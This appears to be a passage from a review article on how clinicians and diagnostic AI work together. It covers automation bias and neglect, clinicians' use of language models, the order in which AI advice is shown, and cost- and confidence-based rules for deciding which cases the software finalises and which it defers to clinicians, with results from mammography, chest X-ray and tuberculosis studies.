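Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier set, but they show the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each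 stage, so the 0.35 figure is less secure than the size of the review suggests.

If the pattern holds in medicine, more accurate software will make the shortfall more common, because more clinicians will work with a program that outperforms them.

The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, but this is weak support for partial autonomy. The researchers call the finding exploratory, and in their example people and AI handle different parts of a task, whereas partial autonomy gives them different patients.

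### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why clinicians gain less from AI than they could. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients, and showed them the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored each answer against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

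The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic program that estimates the probability of each condition from the image alone. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A formula that made the best use of both the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so each had information the other lacked. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, and showing them the clinical history brought their answers only 4% closer to the experts'.

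Seeing the AI's predictions shrank the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. The predictions helped when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. They also did harm when the radiologist, working alone, would have been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly under Bayes' rule. Such a person starts with the odds that the patient has the condition, judged from their own reading, and multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence. That strength is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the AI's output would be if the patient had the condition than if not. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum, and each part can have a weight:

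log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

For a perfect reasoner, both weights are 1. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, the weight on their own evidence (*d*) was 0.88 and the weight on the AI's evidence (*b*) was 0.26. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, reports the same tendency.

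Radiologists who underweight good advice lose some of its benefit, but this cannot by itself make their decisions worse, because they still adjust their judgement in the right direction. The harm came from a second error, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

Suppose a faint opacity makes a radiologist somewhat suspicious and leads the AI to estimate a 40% chance of disease. The radiologist may treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence and become more suspicious, even though it is mostly based on the same opacity. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates after seeing intermediate predictions like this one, whereas correct reasoning would on average have lowered them.

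The researchers then calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI should handle each case. The answer depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs compared with about $10 of a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, a radiologist should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI was most confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. Radiologists also took about 4% longer to read cases with AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly work separately.

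This is the most direct experimental support for dividing cases between clinicians and AI, but nobody in the experiment worked under such a division. The calculation covers one condition at a time, while a real chest X-ray can show several. Like the breast screening simulations, it also assumes that radiologists would read their share of the cases the same way they read the full set. A different program, or one that marks suspicious areas instead of giving probabilities, might lead to different mistakes.

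### Doctors with language models

Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because the doctor has to ask for the advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

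Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, and they suggest that doctors might do better with training in how to phrase their questions. Doctors may also have held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The trial therefore doesn't show whether doctors failed to get the good answer from GPT-4 or got it and rejected it.

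Goh and colleagues also warn against reading the 92% as support for autonomous diagnosis. Clinicians had already chosen and summarised the relevant facts for each case, and a model working alone would have to gather them from a patient.

Later trials have been more favourable to the combination. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case with it, and the extra thought may account for some of the improvement.

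The gains were larger in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, which tested PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature, on 82 cases of rare hormonal and metabolic disorders. PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for unaided junior specialists and 23% for unaided residents. Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed PULSE's. All five improved, to between 48% and 56%, but none matched PULSE.

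Six other doctors had PULSE's output from the start, and some of them outperformed it. The best, a resident, was right in 51 cases, compared with PULSE's 47. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the study's one senior specialist was right in 54 cases without any help. The study therefore contradicts Goh and colleagues on whether doctors benefit from a language model, but it provides only weak evidence that doctors using the model can outperform it.

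### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to see when researchers deliberately include the software's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. The software had marked something on every scan, and on half the scans at least one mark was false. Each radiologist read every scan once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart.

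The AI's false marks easily swayed the three least experienced readers, all in or near their first year of neuroradiology. Without AI, they rated the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they did so in 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers rated these places as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

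Trusting the AI misled the beginners, but it also helped them find more of the real aneurysms, 69% unaided and all of them with AI. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few readings the drop was not statistically significant. Whether better detection is worth a loss of specificity depends on how many false marks the software makes in practice, where far fewer scans contain an aneurysm than in the study.

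Some radiologists may follow the AI's false marks even when they doubt them, and better judgement would not change that. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to recommend follow-up of anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

Other experiments have found similar effects. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which radiologists tended to favour the software's classification even when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which incorrect advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without advice. It also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check.

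Measuring automation bias requires a comparison with unaided performance, because the cases that AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), an experiment with 69 physicians, accuracy was lower on the cases that the AI got wrong even when the physicians saw no AI output. A study that only compares clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong will therefore exaggerate automation bias.

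Automation bias can exist alongside the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues measured, partly because clinicians differ. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier experiments, including one by Gaube and colleagues from 2021, as showing that experienced clinicians often dismiss AI advice whatever its quality, while novices rely too much on incorrect advice. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the weights for each radiologist and found wide variation. In their experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI, so the average effect of zero combines many who gained with many who lost.

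Dismissing correct advice can do as much harm as accepting wrong advice. In the London screening study, for example, arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, although poorly placed marks explained many of those decisions.

Clinicians can accept part of a treatment recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians use software that recommended doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the software and some relied on it, but others followed part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest. A patient could then receive a combination of treatments that neither the software nor the clinician would have chosen alone, and whose effect nobody has measured.

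The automation bias seen in experiments may not fully carry over to practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. Clinical notes by doctors who had the chatbot were almost impossible to tell apart from notes by doctors who worked without it. This suggests that doctors did little copying, but the notes would also have been similar if doctors had paid the chatbot little attention.

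### Does the order of advice matter?

Asking clinicians for their opinion before they see the AI's output is an obvious protection against anchoring. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their answers before seeing it and could then change them.

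The software showed its confidence in each finding and put a red triangle beside those that reached 60%. The AI's evidence is nearly the same just below and just above this threshold, so comparing findings on either side helps isolate the effect of the triangle itself. In the concurrent group, radiologists reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above. In the sequential group, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%. Radiologists in that group had formed their opinions before seeing any triangles and rarely changed them, so this rise probably reflects real differences between the images. The additional rise in the concurrent group is a reasonable measure of anchoring.

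Anchoring almost disappeared for findings that would need urgent care. When the software flagged one of these, radiologists reported it in 67% of cases with concurrent advice and 65% with sequential advice. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may check more carefully themselves when a mistake would be serious.

The sequential group avoided anchoring on the AI but stuck to their own first opinions, changing only about one in twenty of the answers the AI disagreed with. The order of advice affected which mistakes people made more than how many they made. Overall accuracy was 91% with concurrent advice, 90% with sequential advice and 94% for the AI alone. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the concurrent group did better than the sequential group when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%).

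The PULSE study found the opposite effect on agreement. Doctors who gave their own diagnosis first ended up with final answers much closer to the AI's than doctors who saw its output from the start. The correlation between whether the doctor's final answer was right and whether the AI's was right was 0.72 to 0.88 for the first group, and 0.29 to 0.60 for specialists in the second. The two groups were again similarly accurate.

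The tasks probably explain much of the contradiction. An experienced radiologist who has judged a shadow harmless learns little from a red triangle, whereas a junior doctor who hasn't thought of a rare disease may recognise the right answer when somebody names it. But both studies compared small groups made up of different people, so individual habits could also have produced the differences. Neither study gives a hospital good reason to expect that changing the order alone will close the gap with the AI.

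With a chatbot, the clinician's opinion can also influence the AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of eight language models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses, and told the models to make their own analysis. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models left it out of their own lists more often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The increase was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro showed no increase.

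Giving the models an expert's list that included the correct diagnosis raised their success by 20.4 points, but some of that gain came from repeating the list. A doctor could therefore mistake a model's answer for independent confirmation when it partly repeats the doctor's own idea. The models also repeated about a third of the suggested next steps that independent clinicians had judged potentially fatal.

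These simulations suggest some practical remedies. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading opinions in all three models tested, and kept the benefit of good ones. Asking the same question 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in most answers cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%. A doctor can also ask for the model's opinion before giving their own, so that the model's first answer is independent.

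### Can training or better design close the gap?

Defenders of AI support can reply that these faults come from the way clinicians currently receive advice. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations partly support this. If radiologists combined the two sources of information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI, and accuracy would rise substantially. Their preference for separating clinicians from AI therefore depends on these errors persisting.

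Brief instruction does not seem to be enough to remove them. The radiologists in that experiment had learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, studied 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. More specific training might do better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a re-analysis of their data in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from AI, whereas experience did not reliably predict who would gain. Regular feedback on which disagreements with the AI they had settled wrongly would directly address how radiologists judge their own accuracy, but testing it would need a longer study than theirs.

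Long use changes how clinicians respond to AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the cases it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may have stopped questioning them, particularly as the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone. Patient mortality did not change, which is evidence against a large harm but doesn't rule out a small one.

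Explanations are the most popular improvement to the display, but the evidence on them is inconsistent. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance over working alone by more when it included explanations. In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, intensive care clinicians felt more confident with explanations but did not follow the recommendations more often. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations can even increase trust in incorrect advice. To be useful, explanations need to persuade clinicians less when the AI is wrong.

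Giving clinicians something they can check may be more useful. The technique in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* shows them labelled images from other patients to compare with their own patient's. This particularly helped radiologists when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, physicians were about as accurate as without it, which suggests they fell back on their own expertise.

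Selective display follows more directly from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. If uncertain predictions do harm, the software can hide them. The German PRAIM study used such software, and radiologists found more cancers with it. But PRAIM did not compare selective display with showing every prediction, so its results don't isolate the effect of hiding the uncertain ones.

A more radical fix is to let software combine the two opinions. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) asked 11 radiologists to predict from ordinary brain scans whether a tumour would brighten after an injection of contrast dye. The radiologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 69.8% alone and 74.3% with AI. The AI's was 82.4% alone and 84.1% when it took account of the radiologist's answer and stated confidence.

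The last gain is small enough to be chance, and the researchers themselves compare the task to a gamble. Still, the combination did at least as well as the AI only when the AI did the combining. Such a system needs a radiologist to read every scan, so it saves no readings, and the radiologist gives up the final decision. Agarwal and colleagues also note that people who know a formula will adjust their answers may start to answer differently. A radiologist who expects the software to play down a suspicion could overstate it, and the formula would then be applied to opinions unlike those it was built on.

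## How does a system choose which cases to finalise?

A partly autonomous system usually finalises exams that score below a threshold and defers the rest to clinicians. The right threshold depends on the harm of missing a disease, the cost of a clinician's reading and how much that reading would achieve.

### When a reading is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a mammogram shows cancer. If the software finalises the exam as normal, the expected cost is *p* × *M*, where *M* is the cost of missing a cancer. Having a radiologist read it instead costs *R*. The radiologist finds a cancer with probability *s*, so the expected cost of a miss falls to *p* × (1 − *s*) × *M*. Radiologists also recall a share *f* of women without cancer, and each false recall costs *F*. Finalising is cheaper when

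*p* × *M* < *R* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

which simplifies to

*p* × *s* × *M* < *R* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

The left side is the harm that a reading would prevent, and the right side is the burden of the reading, including any false recalls it causes.

Suppose *R* is 1, so that harms are measured in readings, and missing a cancer is as bad as wasting 2,000 readings. With a sensitivity of 0.87, and ignoring false recalls, the software should finalise exams whose probability of cancer is below about 1 in 1,740. If radiologists falsely recall 5% of healthy women and each false recall is as bad as wasting 10 readings, the cut-off rises to about 1 in 1,160. In a population where 0.8% of women have cancer, the average exam has a probability of 1 in 125, so an exam would qualify only if its probability were below about a ninth of the average.

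The relevant sensitivity is the radiologist's on exams near the cut-off. A cancer that the software scores as very unlikely may also be hard for a person to see. If radiologists would catch only half of such cancers, a reading prevents less harm, and the cut-off calculated without false recalls becomes 1 in 1,000.

This rule extends Chow's rule for the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the option to a 1970 paper by Chow. Under Chow's rule, a classifier should answer only when its probability of being wrong is lower than the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. In the example, this threshold is 1 in 2,000, the same as the longer formula gives for a radiologist who never makes a mistake. Because real radiologists do make mistakes, a reading is worth less and the software can finalise slightly more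 cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) similarly derives break-even thresholds from the cost of review and the human error rate.

The hardest number to justify is *M*. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) uses a ratio that earlier researchers inferred from radiologists' behaviour. If experienced American radiologists recall the right number of women, finding a cancer must be worth 162 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy woman. For European double reading, where recall rates are lower, Fan and colleagues estimated a ratio of 111. The ratio in the example, 2,000 to 10, is 200. But radiologists may recall women for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, and the ratio leaves out radiologists' time, which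 is the main thing partial autonomy saves.

### How many cases can the software finalise?

A higher threshold lets the software finalise more exams, but the added exams are riskier to finalise. Researchers plot this trade-off as a risk–coverage curve, where coverage is the share of cases the software finalises and risk is the error rate among them. In an early mammography study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, software scored 2,652 exams from 1 to 10. Reporting exams with scores of 1 or 2 as normal would have reduced reading by 17% but missed 1% of the cancers that radiologists could have found. Including scores up to 5 would have reduced reading by 47% but missed 7% of those cancers.

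An American simulation by Yala and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues re-analysed, shows the trade-off in smaller steps. Each exam had been read by one radiologist, and 0.7% showed cancer.

| Exams finalised by the software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 89.5% | 94.3% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 96.0% |
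| 70% | 75.9% | 97.3% |

The earlier example counted a missed cancer as 2,100 readings and a false recall as 10. By those values, raising the share of cases the software finalises from 10% to 20% is worthwhile. Among 10,000 women, it misses an average of 0.4 more cancers, which counts as about 840 readings, but saves 1,000 readings and 40 false recalls, which count as another 400. Going from 20% to 30% misses one more cancer, or 2,100 readings, and saves only about 1,500. The software should therefore finalise about 20% of cases. If a missed cancer counted as 1,000 readings, the software could finalise 40%, but at 4,000, finalising even the first 10% would only break even. Half a percentage point of sensitivity was about one cancer in this test set, so the best share is uncertain even when these values are known.

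Fan and colleagues considered accuracy but not time saved, and found no threshold at which the software clearly improved on the radiologist alone. The loss of accuracy was not statistically significant until the software finalised more than 30% of exams.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated several workflows on 122,969 Norwegian exams, with results that look more favourable. Clearing the half with the lowest scores reduced the recall rate from 3.2% to 2.6% and cancer detection from 0.61% to 0.60% of exams. Clearing everything below the top score of 10 reduced detection to 0.53%. Clearing half the exams therefore missed about 2% of the detected cancers in Norway, compared with about 9% in the American simulation, so a share that is safe for one program and population may be unsafe for another.

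### Setting the threshold on past cases

Developers usually divide past exams with known outcomes into three sets. They train the software on one, choose the threshold on a validation set and check the result on a test set. To keep 97% of cancers above the threshold, for instance, they rank the validation cancers by score and set the threshold just above the lowest 3%, which is 30 cancers out of 1,000. If the validation set has only 30 cancers, the threshold depends on the one with the lowest score, and a different sample could change it a lot.

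This method needs only scores that rank exams well. The cost rule also needs calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the disease occurs. Of the exams given a probability of 1 in 1,740, about 1 in 1,740 should show cancer. Developers can adjust the scores to fit past frequencies, but calibration at such low probabilities is hard to check because a service would need 17,400 exams near that cut-off to expect ten cancers.

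Conformal methods choose a threshold mainly by counting errors in recent local cases, and rely less on the model's stated probabilities. Suppose a hospital wants no more than 1 in 1,000 finalised exams to contain a cancer. It collects exams with known outcomes, tries different thresholds, and keeps the highest one at which a pessimistic estimate of the error rate stays within that limit. To be 95% confident in a single threshold, it needs about 3,000 exams below that threshold if none contains a cancer, or about 4,700 if one does.

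*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) describes the general aim as controlling errors among the predictions people use, while using as many predictions as possible. *Act or Defer* applies this idea to large medical models, because errors can concentrate among the patients selected for action even when average accuracy is high. The guarantee covers the selected group as a whole, so exams just inside the threshold can be riskier than the limit suggests. It also depends on new patients resembling those in the local sample.

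### Why a good threshold can fail

Sarah Verboom, a Dutch researcher quoted in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), warns that a program's probability of cancer is not always a good guide to its certainty, because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. An overconfident program gives some cancers a probability close to zero, and no clinician would see those cases.

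Unfamiliar images make this worse. A program that has never seen a certain kind of tumour still produces a score, and that score may be low. Jia and colleagues cite studies in which confidence tended to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong predictions or unfamiliar inputs, so a confidence threshold offers some protection, but they advise against relying on it alone.

A change of equipment can shift all of a program's scores. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. With the same threshold for all three, the program failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machine and 4 of the 82 found on the other two. The manufacturer had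 trained the program mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

Blum and colleagues then gave each machine its own threshold, which cut the overall share of exams flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. The program still missed 8 of the 33 cancers in the Philips exams. A new threshold can correct for scores that are all too low, but it cannot help much when the program ranks cancers below healthy exams. The researchers also chose and tested these thresholds on the same exams, which gave the thresholds an advantage.

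A newer mammography machine from the same manufacturer can also change the scores. In Kelly and colleagues' British data, the AI would have recalled 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one. An erroneous rise in scores sends more exams to clinicians, so a service would notice it sooner than a drop, which would clear more cancers. Processing settings may matter too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) checked machines across the UK for differences in these settings.

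A program can become miscalibrated if its patients change, even if its scoring stays the same. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes that decisions based on estimated probabilities shift when the balance of healthy and diseased cases shifts. If a clinic's patients are ten times as likely to have cancer as the screened population, an exam that indicated a 1 in 1,740 chance of cancer in screening would indicate roughly a 1 in 174 chance in the clinic.

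### Decision referral: clearing some exams and warning about others

Leibig and colleagues proposed a system called decision referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Several of them worked for Vara, whose software the PRAIM study later used. The system has two thresholds and works in four steps:

1. The software gives each exam a score between 0 and 1.
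2. It classes exams below the lower threshold as normal.
3. A radiologist reads all the others without seeing the software's output.
4. If the radiologist passes an exam that scored above the upper threshold, the software shows a warning, and the radiologist can reconsider.

In the main version, the researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers in the validation data scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of the healthy exams scored below it. They simulated the system on exams from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. The system's sensitivity was 89.8%, compared with 87.2% for an unaided radiologist, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 93.4%. The software correctly cleared 63% of exams. When the software classified every exam by itself, it was less accurate than the radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity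 of 91.3%.

The study also reports versions with other thresholds, which help separate the effect of the warnings from that of the autonomy. In the table below, the warning threshold stays the same and only the amount of clearing changes.

| Version | Exams correctly cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Warnings, least clearing | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
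| Warnings, more clearing | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Main version | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Warnings, most clearing | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

Sensitivity falls as the software clears more exams. Fan and colleagues explain that this must happen in a simulation of this kind, because clearing an exam can cancel a radiologist's correct recall but can never add one. A version that gave warnings and cleared nothing would therefore have had a sensitivity of at least 91.0%. All of the gain in sensitivity came from the warnings, and autonomy reduced that gain by between 1 and 3 percentage points. But autonomy also produced the gain in specificity and saved most of the reading. A service whose only aim was to find cancers could keep the warnings and have radiologists read every exam.

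The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every warning and that every cleared exam would stay cleared. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that double reading had found. For use in practice, they proposed that the software fill in a normal report and a radiologist keep final oversight, so the system would not be fully autonomous.

In PRAIM, which used the same two-part design, radiologists accepted fewer than half of the warnings, so the simulated gain was probably too high. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI-supported group also found 20 cancers in exams that the software had tagged as normal, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports. If the software had finalised those exams, the cancers would have been missed, or at least diagnosed later.

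Across the whole study, including exams read without AI support, the software tagged 262,055 exams as normal. Radiologists found 45 cancers among them and recalled about 3,000 women who had no cancer. Finalising these exams as normal would have avoided about 67 false recalls per missed cancer, too few to outweigh the miss by the European ratio of 111 false recalls per missed cancer. But it would also have saved about 11,600 readings per missed cancer, which clearly outweighs the miss if one missed cancer is treated as equivalent to 2,000 readings.

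This calculation averages over all the tagged exams, but those just below the threshold carry more risk. A stricter threshold might therefore miss fewer cancers while keeping most of the savings. The tag may also have made radiologists less careful, in which case there were more than 45 cancers to find.

### CoDoC: learning where clinicians do better

Decision referral relies on the software being more accurate than a radiologist when it is confident. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) uses clinicians' past decisions to check where this is true. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described the system, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. Most of the researchers worked at Google or its AI company DeepMind.

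CoDoC is a small program that works with an existing diagnostic AI and does not change it. To set it up, a hospital needs past cases that include the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. CoDoC uses these cases to estimate how often clinicians were right at each level of the score.

Suppose the AI would call exams with a score of 0.2 normal, but clinicians had found three cancers among such exams and falsely recalled five healthy women. CoDoC defers these exams to clinicians if the three detected cancers outweigh the five false recalls, using a weight that the hospital chooses. This is the cost rule from earlier with the price of a reading set to zero, and with the clinicians' sensitivity and false recalls measured at each score. Few cancers fall at any one score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

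Once in use, CoDoC uses only the score to determine whether to accept the AI's answer or leave the case to clinicians, who decide in their usual way without seeing the AI's output. The results below list sensitivity first, then specificity.

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, deferring to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
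| Mammograms from a New York hospital, deferring to one radiologist | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, the AI product that gained most | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |

The British test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months. CoDoC cut human readings from 2.1 per exam to 0.7. The researchers report 25% fewer false positives, though the rounded figures in the table imply about a fifth. With a different weight, CoDoC raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. The researchers call this specificity non-inferior because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is generous for screening, because a 5-point fall from 96.1% would more than double the false recalls.

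In the New York test, CoDoC cut readings by 53%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so a single cancer changes sensitivity by about 3 points. The researchers also tried an AI on an American screening population it had not been trained for. Its accuracy dropped, but after CoDoC had learned from 8,783 local exams, the combination still outperformed both the AI and the radiologists. Local tuning can therefore offset some of the accuracy lost when software moves to a new place.

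The tuberculosis evaluation used five commercial AI products and X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. The AI or a radiologist decided who should have a laboratory sputum test. For three of the products, CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, with a radiologist reading the X-rays of one in every three or four people.

CoDoC made no improvement for the two most accurate products. To find out why, the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test cases and choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Even then, it hardly improved on the AI. The radiologists may still have been right in some cases where these products were wrong, but the AI's scores could not be used to identify those cases. A hospital can run the same check on its own data before it pays clinicians to read deferred cases.

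Dvijotham and colleagues, like Leibig and colleagues, worked entirely with past decisions. Prospective studies have since put cleared mammograms to a real test.

### Newer work on learning to defer

CoDoC is a simple form of learning to defer, in which a program learns from past results when to hand a case to an expert. More complex versions also use the image or the patient's data, and some train the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together. A better measure of uncertainty can make deferral more selective. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added such a measure to a system for detecting fluid around the lungs. The system then deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

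Verboom and colleagues took a similar approach to 41,469 Dutch mammograms. Their software estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty, and decided an exam only when the uncertainty was low. The researchers set the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of exams, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for double reading, according to RSNA. The AI was better at telling cancers from healthy exams when it was certain (an AUC of 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to need a radiologist. The AI made 19% of all recall decisions by itself.

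The expert that receives a deferred case can be another model instead of a clinician. In *ConfTriage* (2026), a language model estimates whether a lung nodule is malignant and passes uncertain cases to a specialised image classifier. A high deferral rate in a system like this does not mean clinicians are checking more cases.

Most studies of learning to defer have used simulated experts, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI advice. The AI alone was right in 92.0% of judgements, radiologists alone in 91.9%, and radiologists with AI in 92.3%. A standard system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

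Sun and colleagues then added a third option, a radiologist with AI advice, which gives the same three routes that Jia and colleagues propose. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system sent 38% of judgements to a radiologist. The improvement is surprisingly large, given that the three routes were almost equally accurate on average. The dataset was small, and the researchers had to merge the radiologists' answers into a single average reader. They found the same pattern in two larger datasets, but in those they had to simulate both the AI and the effect of its advice.

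The best version did as well when given only the condition in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, as when also given the AI's output. Adding the image did not help. In this dataset, at least, the system seems to have learned which route suited each condition, and to have gained nothing from trying to predict which individual patients the AI would get wrong.

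## What should count besides the AI's confidence?

A confidence score calculated from an image takes no account of what the image does not show, such as the patient's symptoms or medical history. Nor does it measure how much harm a mistake would do. Jia and colleagues therefore propose a wider set of rules, called delegation criteria, for deciding who handles each case. Their scheme, autonomous decision support, has three routes:

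- **AI only:** the software's prediction becomes the final decision.
- **Clinician only:** the software makes no prediction, and a clinician decides as usual.
- **Clinician and AI together:** the clinician sees the prediction and the reasons for it, then decides.

### The six factors

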